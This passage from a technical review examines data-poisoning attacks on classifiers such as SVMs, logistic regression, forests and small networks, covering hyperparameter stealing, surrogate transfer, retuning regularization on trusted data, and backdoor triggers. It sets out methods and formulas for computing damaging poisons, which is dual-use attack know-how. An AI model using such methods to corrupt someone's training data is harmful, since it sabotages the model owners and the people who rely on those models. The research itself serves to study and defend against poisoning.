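For example, training the one-weight ridge classifier from earlier on its nine clean points with α = 10 gives a weight of 9/19, or 0.474. An attacker who knows the nine points and the weight can compute α = (9 − 9 × 0.474)/0.474, which is 10 apart from rounding.

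Wang and Gong tested the method on six datasets, with constants from 0.001 to 1,000. For regression methods, including ridge regression, the relative error of the estimate was below 0.0001. They also attacked logistic regression, SVMs and small neural networks. The estimates were still accurate, though less exact, for learners whose training stops slightly short of the minimum. An owner who publishes a model's weights can round them to make the estimate less accurate. Rounding gave more protection to models that penalize squared weights than to those that penalize absolute weights, and more to logistic regression than to SVMs with the ordinary hinge loss.

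The method requires the victim's training data, learning algorithm and weights. Wang and Gong show that an attacker without the weights can first recover them by querying the model. The transfer attacker in the 2019 study has none of this information and cannot send queries. Using similar data instead of the real training set can make the estimate inaccurate. In the ridge example, if one of the attacker's nine points had the opposite label, the estimate would be 5.8 instead of 10.

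An attacker who meets the requirements for hyperparameter stealing already knows the data, the algorithm and the weights, and has little use for a surrogate. This attacker needs only the regularization constant in the Hessian to compute poisons against the victim itself. Hyperparameter stealing therefore helps complete a white-box attack more than it helps a transfer attack. A transfer attacker has to guess the penalty, perhaps from the learner's usual settings, or send a mixture of poisons from several surrogates.

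### Later research on smooth surrogates

Later evasion studies have qualified the finding that attacks transfer better from smoother surrogates. Most concern deep image networks, so they are only indirect evidence about how poisoning transfers among small classifiers.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied surrogates that were adversarially trained, meaning trained on inputs altered by an evasion attack. Training with small alterations produced better surrogates than ordinary training, but the benefit shrank and then disappeared as the alterations grew. They attribute this to a trade-off. Larger alterations make the surrogate steadily smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less from one input to the next, but they also make its gradient less similar to the victim's.

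Zhang and colleagues say their results partly conflict with the 2019 finding that stronger regularization produces better surrogates. They also prove a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers. The bound rises with smoothness and falls in proportion to √(2 − 2s), where s is the lowest gradient similarity between the two models on any input. The square root is zero when the gradients always point the same way and reaches 1 at a similarity of 0.5. Penalizing the input gradient produced the smoothest surrogates, but attacks from less smooth surrogates trained with a different method sometimes transferred better because those surrogates' gradients were more similar to the victims'. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods.

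In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), the surrogates with the strongest preference for simple functions produced the most effective attacks between two image networks. One intermediate setting was an exception, which the paper attributes to that surrogate's greater robustness. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) took one surrogate from each tenth of a ranking of 68 defended networks. A surrogate's resistance to white-box attack did not predict how well attacks on it transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. With about ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

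Some evidence from evasion attacks also supports matching the surrogate to the victim. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 photographs and found that those of defended victims aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Attacks adapted to a defended victim were also less effective against ordinary victims. These results resemble the poisoning results on faces, where the best surrogate depended on the victim's regularization.

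Simple surrogates can still work against far larger victims. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), attacks computed on logistic regression fooled classifiers built on language models 50.5% of the time, compared with 50.1% for attacks computed on XGBoost, a much more flexible learner based on decision trees.

Transfer comparisons can also mislead if a surrogate has learned its task badly. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) transferred evasion attacks in both directions between a small neural network and a simulated quantum classifier. They measured damage as the drop in macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives both classes equal weight. Attacks computed on the network lowered the quantum classifier's macro-F1 by 0.268, while attacks computed on the quantum classifier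 lowered the network's by only 0.058. This 4.6-fold difference made attacks appear to transfer much better from the network to the quantum classifier than the other way.

The cause was the network's poor fit. It had trained on data in which 71% of the examples were positive, with no correction for the imbalance, and it labelled 96.6% of inputs positive, so an attack could change few of its correct answers. After Islam and Shihavuddin weighted the two classes equally in training, the losses were 0.211 and 0.242, and the ratio fell to 0.9. With an RBF SVM in place of the network, the ratio was 0.006, although this changed the type of learner as well as the quality of the fit.

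A strong penalty can cause a similar problem by restricting the weights so much that the model fits its data poorly. On digits, the strongly regularized linear SVM had the same clean error as the weakly regularized one, so a worse fit does not explain why it was such a bad poisoning surrogate. On faces, its clean error was higher, so a worse fit may have contributed there.

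## Experiments that change or retune the victim's regularization

White-box experiments do not measure transfer, but they can isolate the effect of regularization better than transfer experiments. The researcher keeps the learner and data the same, changes the penalty, and computes new poisons for each version of the victim, so a poor match between surrogate and victim cannot distort the comparison.

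### Fixed penalties on malware and regression data

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, trained linear classifiers to detect malicious PDF files. Each of the 114 features is the number of times a keyword occurs in a file. They capped the counts at 20 because an attacker who could add any number of keywords would have unlimited influence on training.

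All the classifiers minimized squared error but used different penalties. Ridge penalizes the squares of the weights. LASSO penalizes their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects features. The elastic net combines the two penalties, here in equal parts.

Each of five repetitions used 300 training files, 5,000 test files and up to 75 added poisons, or 20% of the resulting training set. LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%, and the errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Randomly chosen training points with flipped labels did much less damage than the optimized poisons.

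Xiao and colleagues tuned each penalty's strength for good performance and did not report errors at other strengths. Their experiment therefore compares kinds of penalty and can't show whether a heavier ridge penalty would have helped.

Ridge's small advantage may come partly from the Hessian in their formula for the poisoning gradient. The ridge penalty adds its constant to the Hessian in every direction, and the elastic net adds half as much. LASSO adds nothing, because the absolute value function has no curvature away from zero, so once LASSO has selected a feature, only the fit to the data limits small changes in its weight. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge also helps by spreading its weight over more features, which reduces the impact of each training point.

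The poisons disrupted feature selection sooner than they did accuracy. In one test, Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 features with the largest weights before and after poisoning. For LASSO, poisoning less than 5% of the data reduced the overlap to close to what chance would give, which is about eight shared features for two random sets of 30 out of 114.

Poisons computed on a separate sample of 300 files gave about the same results. This tests transfer only narrowly, because the attacker still knew the victim's learning algorithm and penalty.

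In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea, Biggio and colleagues (2018) attacked linear regression models to raise their mean squared error. Their white-box attack differentiates the optimality conditions of training, as Xiao and colleagues did. Another attack, which needs less knowledge, draws points from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the clean data, pushes their features to the edges of the permitted range, queries the model, and gives each point a target value at the opposite extreme from the prediction. The researchers chose the regularization constant by cross-validation on clean data.

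Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tried the same tuning method on four regression datasets. The selected penalties were so light that the models performed almost as they did without them, so the researchers set the regularization constant to zero for their experiments. The datasets have between 13 and 88 features and between 253 and 9,868 training examples, so the clean models probably had little overfitting for a penalty to correct. Cross-validation on clean data selects a penalty that suits ordinary noise, without testing whether it resists an attack.

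*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, also from 2026, keeps λ at 1 on all eight of its datasets, so it has no results at different penalties either. Because its objective sums the losses, adding poisoned examples weakens regularization slightly at the same λ. With 125 poisoned and 500 clean examples, the penalty's weight relative to the average loss falls by a fifth.

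### When the owner tunes the penalty again

All of these studies, like the 2019 transfer study, keep the constants fixed as the number of poisons grows. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues argued that experiments with fixed penalties make regularization look less useful than it is, because an owner who tunes the penalty on data may arrive at a different value after an attack. They repeated the argument in a shorter paper, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), and ran their largest experiments for *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023).

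All three papers include a small example in which logistic regression is trained on 32 two-dimensional points plus one poisoning point. The poisoning point tilted the decision boundary considerably when there was no regularization penalty, but barely moved it under a heavy one. When the penalty was then tuned separately for each of many positions of the poisoning point, the best penalty was much heavier at positions where the point could do a lot of harm than at those where it could do little.

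To find the best penalty, the owner needs some data that the attacker has not changed. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume a small trusted validation set, for example from sources the owner can verify. Cross-validation on the poisoned data cannot replace this set, because poisoned points would end up in both the training and validation parts of each split.

The owner now chooses λ to minimize the loss on the trusted set, while the attacker chooses the poisons D_p to maximize the same loss:

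$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_w \; \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \lambda,\, w\big)$$

Training is still the inner problem, but two parties now compete in the outer problem. The attacker knows the training data, the learner and the trusted set, but cannot change the trusted set.

In the formula, the owner chooses λ first, and the attacker then finds the worst poisons for it. A real owner who retunes would choose λ after the poisons arrive, which is an advantage, so an exact solution of the formula could overstate the damage to such an owner but never understate it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues update λ and the poisons together by gradient steps and may reach only a local solution, so their results lack this guarantee.

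### Computing gradients through training

Each update requires the derivatives of the validation loss with respect to the poisons and to λ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compute both by reverse-mode differentiation, which works backward through the training steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues had used the same method to poison a network in 2017.

The forward pass trains the model for T steps of gradient descent with step size η:

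$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t)$$

The backward pass starts from the slope of the validation loss at the final weights, and then works out how much a small change in the weights at each earlier step would have affected that loss:

$$v_T = \nabla_w L(D_{\text{val}}, w_T), \qquad v_t = \big(I - \eta\,\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}(w_t)\big)\,v_{t+1}$$

A poison influences every training step, so its gradient adds up the effects over all of them. The derivative with respect to λ has the same form:

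$$\nabla_{x_c} L = -\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t)\big)\,v_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda} = -\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t^\top v_{t+1}$$

The second formula is for a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². If larger weights would raise the validation loss, then w_t and v_{t+1} point in similar directions and the derivative is negative, so the owner should increase λ.

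The backward pass approximates the inverse Hessian that appears in the exact poisoning gradient. For a model with one weight and constant curvature h, it computes the sum η(1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …). With a small enough step size η, this sum approaches 1/h as the number of steps grows. A heavier penalty increases h, which makes the sum smaller.

After each backward pass, the algorithm moves the poisoning points up their gradient and λ down its gradient, keeps both within their permitted ranges, and retrains the model. Using too few training steps T gives a poor estimate of the gradient, while using too many can make the solution fit the validation set too closely.

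### Four ways to set the penalty

The 2023 study uses three image tasks, each with two classes: 0s and 8s from MNIST, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), and airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each training set has 5,000 images. The trusted set has 500 images for the first two tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. All results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

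The attacker replaces up to 1,750 training images, or 35%, with mislabelled poisons. The algorithm optimizes 350 poisons at a time, so on MNIST it adjusts 274,400 pixel values together. It then holds those poisons fixed, resets λ and optimizes the next 350.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four policies for logistic regression, and computed separate poisons against each. The results for a penalty on squared weights are as follows:

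| Policy | Penalty constant | Error without an attack | Error as poisons increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | Low | Rises steeply |
| Very heavy penalty | 1,000, or 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Tuned on clean data | Chosen by five-fold cross-validation, then kept | Low | Rises steeply |
| Learned on trusted data | Learned again at each level of poisoning | About the same as with no penalty | Rises moderately |

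Cross-validation on clean data therefore gave little protection. This policy was the most similar to the tuning in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, so the result supports the objection that their experiment understated how much regularization can help. When the algorithm learned the penalty on trusted data, the penalty grew with the share of poisoning points and then levelled off. At high levels of poisoning, learning the penalty this way worked about as well as fixing it at a very high value, and it did not worsen performance on clean data as the very high value did.

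Without regularization, the poisons made the weights larger, and the learned penalty counteracted this. A learned penalty on absolute weights limited the damage about as well as one on squared weights, although LASSO, which also penalizes absolute weights, had done worst in the malware experiment. The owner's method of choosing the penalty's strength therefore seems to have mattered more than the type of penalty.

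The size of the benefit is less certain, because the poison search may work less well against some policies than others, as it did against the strongly regularized linear SVM in the 2019 study. A similar failure here could make the heavy and learned penalties look more protective than they are. Testing each victim on the poisons computed for the other three would help check this, but this study reports results only for the attack designed for each victim's own policy.

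The comparison also leaves out two options many owners would consider. One is cross-validation on the poisoned data, the obvious choice for an owner who does not suspect an attack. The other is training on the trusted images alone. The 2019 digit classifiers were accurate after training on only 500 clean images, so a trusted set of that size could be enough. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues aimed to show what ordinary tuning can achieve, and they say more specialized methods could make better use of the trusted data.

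Retuning could also make it harder for a transfer attacker to match the victim's regularization. An attacker who estimates the victim's penalty from its usual settings would guess too low if the owner raises the penalty after the poisons arrive. The attacker would then have crafted the poisons on a surrogate with weaker regularization than the victim, and such poisons usually did less damage in the 2019 experiments. None of these studies tested transfer to a victim that retunes.

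### The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness

The very heavy penalty kept the model from fitting clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no fixed value is safe, because too light a penalty leaves the model open to attack and too heavy a penalty reduces its accuracy when there is no attack. They advised organizations that train on untrusted data to readjust their hyperparameters regularly.

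An original example with a ridge classifier shows why the best penalty can grow during an attack. There are 100 clean training points and no intercept. The first feature is 1 for positive points and −1 for negative ones. The second is noise, equally often 0.5 and −0.5 in both classes. The attacker adds copies of the point (1, 1) with label −1, and the owner has trusted data with the same distribution as the clean points. The table gives the mean squared error on the trusted data:

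| Poisons added | No penalty | α = 1,000 | Best α | Loss at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 11 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 13 | 0.38 |

Without a penalty, the classifier can fit many of the poisoned points by putting a large negative weight on the noisy feature, which adds error on clean points. A penalty shrinks that weight, but it also shrinks the useful weight on the first feature. With no poisoned points, the penalty only does harm, so the best α is zero. As poisoned points are added, the penalty helps more and the best α rises, but it soon levels off because the penalty's harm also grows.

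Retuning reduces the loss by only 6–10% in this example. The very heavy penalty makes the loss more stable but keeps it far above the unpenalized model's loss under the strongest attack, so stability alone is a poor measure of robustness. None of the models in the table misclassifies a clean point, so an owner who minimizes loss may be solving a problem that has not yet affected the predictions.

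### Small neural networks

The 2019 transfer experiments could not show whether weight decay protects networks against poisons designed for them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on networks with two hidden layers, which have 25,393 parameters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 198,785 for CIFAR-10. A network's final weights depend on its random starting weights, so the attack used new starting weights each time it updated the poisons, to avoid producing poisons that work for only one start.

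The results resembled those for logistic regression. Without a penalty, error rose considerably under attack. A very heavy penalty kept error fairly stable under attack but raised it when there was no attack. With a learned penalty, error rose only moderately under attack, and error without an attack was lower than with either fixed setting. The experiments did not include tuning by cross-validation on clean data because it would have taken too much computation.

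Regularization reduced the damage more for the networks than for logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the networks' greater capacity, which gives an attacker more ways to change the decision boundary. In the 2019 study, weight decay had made almost no difference to networks. The 2023 attack, however, targeted the networks directly. The 2023 study also tested a much wider range of penalties, though the constants are hard to compare because the two studies write the loss differently.

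In the 2020 version of the research, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues poisoned a network that told dogs from fish using 2,048 features that a larger image network had extracted from photographs. The victim had 266,433 parameters and was trained on 512 examples. With a very light penalty, its error reached 12% when 16.6% of the training data were poisons, whereas with a learned penalty, error rose moderately and stopped rising once about 10% of the data were poisons.

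They also let the algorithm learn a separate penalty for each layer. The later layers' penalties grew faster than the first layer's, which suggests that the attack affects the later layers most. In the 2023 experiments, the difference between layers shrank at high levels of poisoning. Separate penalties gave almost the same test error as a single one, so they seem more useful for studying an attack than for defending against it.

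### How much trusted data the owner needs

In these experiments, the attacker also uses the owner's trusted set to compute the poisons, and a larger set helps the attacker find poisons that do damage beyond the trusted examples. For logistic regression without a penalty, a larger set raised test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made little difference on Fashion-MNIST.

When the algorithm learned the penalty, smaller trusted sets led to lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but larger ones did on CIFAR-10. Regularization reduced the damage at every size Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tried, especially under strong attacks.

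These results assume that the attacker has a copy of the trusted set. An owner who keeps it secret could gain more from a larger set, because the extra examples would improve the choice of penalty without directly helping the attacker. The trusted data must also represent the inputs the model will receive later, or the owner may choose a penalty that works well on the trusted set but poorly in use.

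### Combining regularization with outlier detection

In the experiments with learned penalties, the owner trains on every image, but many real owners would first try to remove suspicious examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied attacks designed to get past such filters. According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, its results for a linear SVM suggest that stronger regularization can sometimes make outlier detectors less effective. They add that the two studies cannot be compared directly because each assumes a different attacker.

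A penalty that helps when the owner keeps every example could therefore help less, or even do harm, when the owner also filters the data. One possible reason is that a heavy penalty pulls the model's outputs toward zero for all inputs, which brings the losses on clean and poisoned points closer together. This could make poisoned points harder to find for detectors that look for unusually high losses.

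Detectors can also fail without any regularization. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) ran regression experiments with no penalty and kept the poisons close to the pattern of the clean data. Several defenses left the model with a higher error than it had with no defense. One was TRIM, from Jagielski and colleagues, which repeatedly retrains the model on the examples with the lowest loss. When the poisons have already pulled the model toward them, some clean examples have higher losses than the poisons, and TRIM removes those clean examples.

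The same paper proposes BayesClean, a defense that first learns a penalty and the noise level from the poisoned training data, without a trusted set. It then removes examples that lie too far from the model's predictions, given the uncertainty of those predictions. BayesClean did better than most of the other defenses when poisons made up more than about 20–30% of the data. The experiments do not separate the effect of the learned penalty from that of removing examples, so they provide no evidence that an owner can safely retune a penalty on poisoned data alone.

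### Regularization and backdoors

Regularization can also make backdoor attacks less effective. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) studied how quickly models learn to associate a trigger with the attacker's chosen class. They found that the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples, the size and visibility of the trigger, and the model's complexity, which its hyperparameters control. For some hyperparameter settings, the model was accurate on clean inputs and the backdoor failed.

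This fits how a penalty affects a linear classifier. A small trigger covers only a few pixels, so those pixels need large weights to change a prediction, and a penalty on squared weights discourages large weights. A larger or more visible trigger can have the same effect with smaller weights, so an attacker can use one to get around the penalty. An owner who tests only clean accuracy would have trouble finding the safe settings, because a successful backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

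## Comparisons across types of learner and across datasets

In the 2019 experiments, stronger regularization usually made a learner harder to poison. But the most flexible victims were among the least affected on the digit data, so low complexity does not protect models in general.

### Forests and networks in the 2019 experiments

Demontis and colleagues tested the same poisons on two random forests and three neural networks. The next table gives each victim's average percentage error over the eight surrogates at 20% poisoning, followed by the highest percentage error that any one surrogate caused. The last row shows a strongly regularized linear SVM for comparison.

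| Victim | Digits, clean | Digits, average / highest | Faces, clean | Faces, average / highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, unlimited depth | 5 | 5 / 5 | 21 | 27 / 30 |
| Forest, depth up to 6 | 5 | 5 / 6 | 22 | 27 / 31 |
| Two-layer network, no weight decay | 4 | 8 / 12 | 16 | 29 / 33 |
| Two-layer network, weight decay | 4 | 7 / 11 | 17 | 29 / 34 |
| Convolutional network | 4 | 7 / 11 | 26 | 35 / 37 |
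| Linear SVM, L | 4 | 13 / 26 | 17 | 28 / 41 |

On digits, the poisons left the forests' error almost unchanged. The networks' average error rose by three or four points, compared with nine for the SVM. Limiting tree depth, which lowers a forest's complexity, made as little difference as weight decay did in the networks.

On the face data, the networks lost most of this advantage. The SVM's average error rose by 11 points, and that of the two-layer networks rose slightly more. The forests' error rose by only five or six points, though it started higher. Changing the dataset therefore affected the networks' results far more than weight decay did.

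The forests' resistance depended on the kind of change the attacker made. Under transferred evasion on digits, with a budget of 1, their average errors were 49% and 51%, while no other victim averaged more than 18%. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found one that split on whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's prediction. On malware, where the attacker could add only ten features to an app, the forests missed 6% of the altered malware, one percentage point more than without an attack.

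### Why the poisons did so little harm on digits

Demontis and colleagues attribute this resistance to capacity, which lets forests and networks fit outlying points separately. A decision tree can split the data on one pixel at a time until a mislabelled image is in a small region of its own. The poison then affects only the tree's labels for test images in that region, and the tree casts just one of the forest's 100 votes. A linear classifier can fit a distant poisoning point only by moving a boundary that applies to every image.

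The networks' results partly fit this explanation. Strongly regularized linear surrogates produced visibly distorted digits, which should be easy to fit separately, and these raised the networks' error to 6% at most. The weakly regularized linear SVM's poisons still looked like ordinary digits with the wrong label. A network can't easily fit those without affecting similar images, and they raised the error to 10–12%. The strongly regularized RBF SVM is an exception, because its poisons were also visibly distorted but raised the error to 9–11%.

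A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so it cannot isolate each of 125 poisoning points, yet the forest limited to that depth did about as well as the one with unlimited depth. The vote among many trees may matter more than the capacity of each tree.

The forests and networks may also have resisted the poisons because nobody designed the poisons for them. A forest has no gradient for the attack to follow, and the attack used in 2019 could not handle a network's training problem. The weakly regularized RBF SVM looked about as resistant as the networks until the attacker used a matching surrogate, so an attack designed for networks might expose a similar weakness.

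A third possibility is that the surrogates' gradients were poorly aligned with those of the networks. Demontis and colleagues measured alignment for poisoning only among the eight surrogates, so their results cannot confirm this. In their evasion experiments on digits, the eight simpler surrogates had an average alignment of 0.46 with the network without weight decay and 0.53 with the one with it. Those values are not unusually low, but evasion gradients treat the model as fixed, so they may differ from poisoning gradients. Gradient alignment has no clear meaning for forests, because a small change to a training pixel either leaves a tree unchanged or changes it abruptly.

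Attacking the network directly helps tell these explanations apart. If the network still resists, the reason cannot be poor alignment or the choice of surrogate. In 2023 experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, direct attacks considerably raised the error of networks trained without a regularization penalty, so capacity alone does not make a network resistant.

### Attacks computed against networks

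The 2017 transfer test by Muñoz-González and colleagues also included direct attacks. They tested logistic regression, Adaline and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. The spam data describe each email by the presence or absence of 54 words, and the ransomware data describe each program by 400 yes-or-no features.

On the spam dataset, direct attacks raised the two linear classifiers' error to as much as 30% and the network's to as much as 25%. On the ransomware dataset, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. Its greater flexibility therefore gave it at most a small advantage, and only on spam.

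Poisons computed on the linear classifiers harmed the network noticeably, though less than they harmed the other linear classifier. Poisons computed on the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. Since the linear classifiers were easy to poison directly, this weak transfer probably reflects the poisons more than the victims. The network's gradient may have pointed in directions that were unhelpful for attacking linear models, or the search on the network may have found weaker poisons.

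They also attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, trained to distinguish three digits. Ten poisons among 1,000 training images did not significantly raise the network's error, whereas ten poisons computed on logistic regression raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%. The poisons computed on logistic regression had no effect on the network, and those computed on the network affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips did. With so few poisons and only five repetitions, this is weak evidence about how the network would respond to a larger attack.

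Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran a larger test, with all ten MNIST digits and 42,000 training images. They added poisons equal to 3% of the training set. They trained a second neural network to turn real images into poisons, keeping the correct labels, instead of adjusting each poison separately. The attack alternates between one update of this generator and 20 training steps for the victim. Each generator update uses the inverse-Hessian formula from the poisoning gradient, with an iterative method that avoids computing the inverse.

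The next table compares their attack with three others. It gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points:

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient attack from 2017 | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Improved min-max attack | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Generator attack | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks are generally more robust than logistic regression, and that the convolutional network is the most robust of the three models. Because they computed the optimized attacks against each victim, a mismatch between surrogate and victim cannot explain these differences. But the networks' apparent robustness depended heavily on the attack. Replacing the 2017 attack with the generator multiplied the three-layer network's loss by about four and the convolutional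 network's by about 12, but barely changed the result for logistic regression. Attacks on networks that are stronger than the generator may also exist.

The choice of measure also affects which model appears most vulnerable. Measured by relative increase in error, the most vulnerable was the convolutional network, the most flexible model. Without an attack, logistic regression misclassified 7.65% of the images and the convolutional network 0.87%. The generator attack multiplied the error of logistic regression by 1.4, that of the three-layer network by 1.8 and that of the convolutional network by 2.3.

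On color photographs from CIFAR-10, the larger network did worse by either measure. The generator attack lowered accuracy by 4.3 points for a small convolutional network and by 5.5 points for ResNet-18, a much deeper network. ResNet-18 started with an error of only 5%, so its error roughly doubled. Lu and colleagues had to split the data into eight parts to attack ResNet-18, which makes the comparison less exact. They did not vary the penalty in these comparisons, and the learners differ in architecture as well as capacity, so the results cannot show which difference matters.

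Training set size also affects these comparisons. Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks on the digits 1 and 7, keeping the poisons at 3% as the training set grew, and found that larger sets were harder to poison. The 2019 experiments used only 300 to 500 clean training examples, so they may overstate the damage the same share of poisons would do in a larger dataset.

### Label flips that favor no learner

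Random label flips avoid the problem of poisons designed for one learner, since the attacker computes nothing against any model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest of 100 trees under such flips. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST. They picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

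| Learner | MNIST, 5% / 10% / 20% | Fashion-MNIST, 5% / 10% / 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.4 / 4.2 / 7.1 | 1.9 / 3.2 / 5.0 |
| Linear SVM | 2.8 / 3.6 / 5.0 | 5.2 / 6.6 / 6.0 |
| Random forest | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.6 / 0.2 |

The forest had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets and lost less than one point in every case. Poor transfer from a surrogate cannot explain this, so it supports the idea that forests tolerate isolated wrong labels. Similarly, the label flips of Lu and colleagues hardly affected their networks.

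However, random label flips are a weak attack. They spread wrong labels thinly over the data, which a vote among trees handles most easily, while an attacker could concentrate them in one region. That a forest resists random flips is therefore poor evidence that it would resist poisons computed for a forest.

Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed and one setting per learner. A difference of half a point is ten test images, so the small ups and downs in the forest's results mean little. The comparison between the two linear learners is also uncertain, since logistic regression lost more on MNIST at 20% and the SVM lost more on Fashion-MNIST. The experiment compares three models, each at a single setting, so it can't show how any of them responds to regularization.

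The same forest gave no protection against backdoors. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square on some training images and labelled all of those images as class 0. On MNIST, the forest then assigned every test image with the square to class 0, while its clean accuracy fell by at most half a point. The two linear learners were almost as easy to backdoor. A model that can fit unusual examples without disturbing the rest may resist an availability attack, but backdoor attacks rely on that same ability.

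### Predicting vulnerability from the data

For linear classifiers, the dataset may matter more than the choice of learner. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked linear SVMs and logistic regression with full knowledge of each victim. They added poisoning points equal to 3% of the clean data and reported results for the most damaging of several attacks.

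They explain the differences between datasets with three quantities, which they calculate after projecting the data onto the clean model's weight vector:

- separation, the distance between the average outputs of the two classes;
- spread, the standard deviation of the outputs within each class;
- constraint size, the distance between the lowest and highest outputs that a permitted poison can have.

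A linear learner should be harder to poison when its classes are far apart compared with both their spread and the constraint size. The table gives errors in percent, increases in percentage points, and both ratios for the SVM:

| Dataset | Clean SVM error | Increase, SVM / logistic | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ constraint size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 / 2.3 | 6.9 | 0.24 |
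| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 6.3 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 / 2.5 | 9.7 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 / 5.8 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| Dog or fish | 0.8 | 7.9 / 6.8 | 5.1 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9 | 31.9 / 33.1 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2 | 33.1 / 33.0 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

The two learners differ by at most 1.2 points on any dataset, while the datasets differ by about 30 points. Clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. Suya and colleagues filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails nearest the SVM's boundary, which reduced the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack did about as much damage as before.

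### How separation and constraint size limit an attack

Suya and colleagues prove their most exact result for a single feature. The two classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, poisons must lie between −u and u, and the victim minimizes hinge loss. The weight can only be +1 or −1, and the intercept is free. The best attack then uses at most two kinds of poison, positively labeled points at −u and negatively labeled points at u. It reverses the sign of the weight or, if that isn't possible, shifts the boundary.

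In an example constructed for this report, suppose the classes sit at −1 and 1 with almost no spread, and the poisons equal 3% of the clean data. With the correct weight, the clean points have zero loss and each poison has a loss of 1 + u. With the reversed weight, the poisons have zero loss and each clean point has a loss of 2. The reversed weight has the lower total loss once 0.03(1 + u) exceeds 2, which requires a u of about 66. The victim then misclassifies every clean point. If each class has a standard deviation of 1, a u of about 53 is enough for the reversal.

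In the example without spread, the ratio of separation to constraint size is 0.015 at the point of reversal. Enron's ratio is lower, at 0.01, and the ratios for all other datasets in the table are well above 0.015. The match may be a coincidence, because a real SVM has many weights and can shrink them instead of reversing them.

For data with many features, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper bound. With hinge loss and a clean model w_c, it is

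$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}}(w_c) + \epsilon\,(1 + \text{constraint size})$$

where ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean points. Well-separated classes with little spread make the first term small, and a narrow permitted range limits the second. The bound uses the same idea as the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues, and it is loose in practice. Even after Suya and colleagues searched for weights that gave a tighter bound, the approximate limit was 20% for 1s and 7s and 35% for dogs and fish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%.

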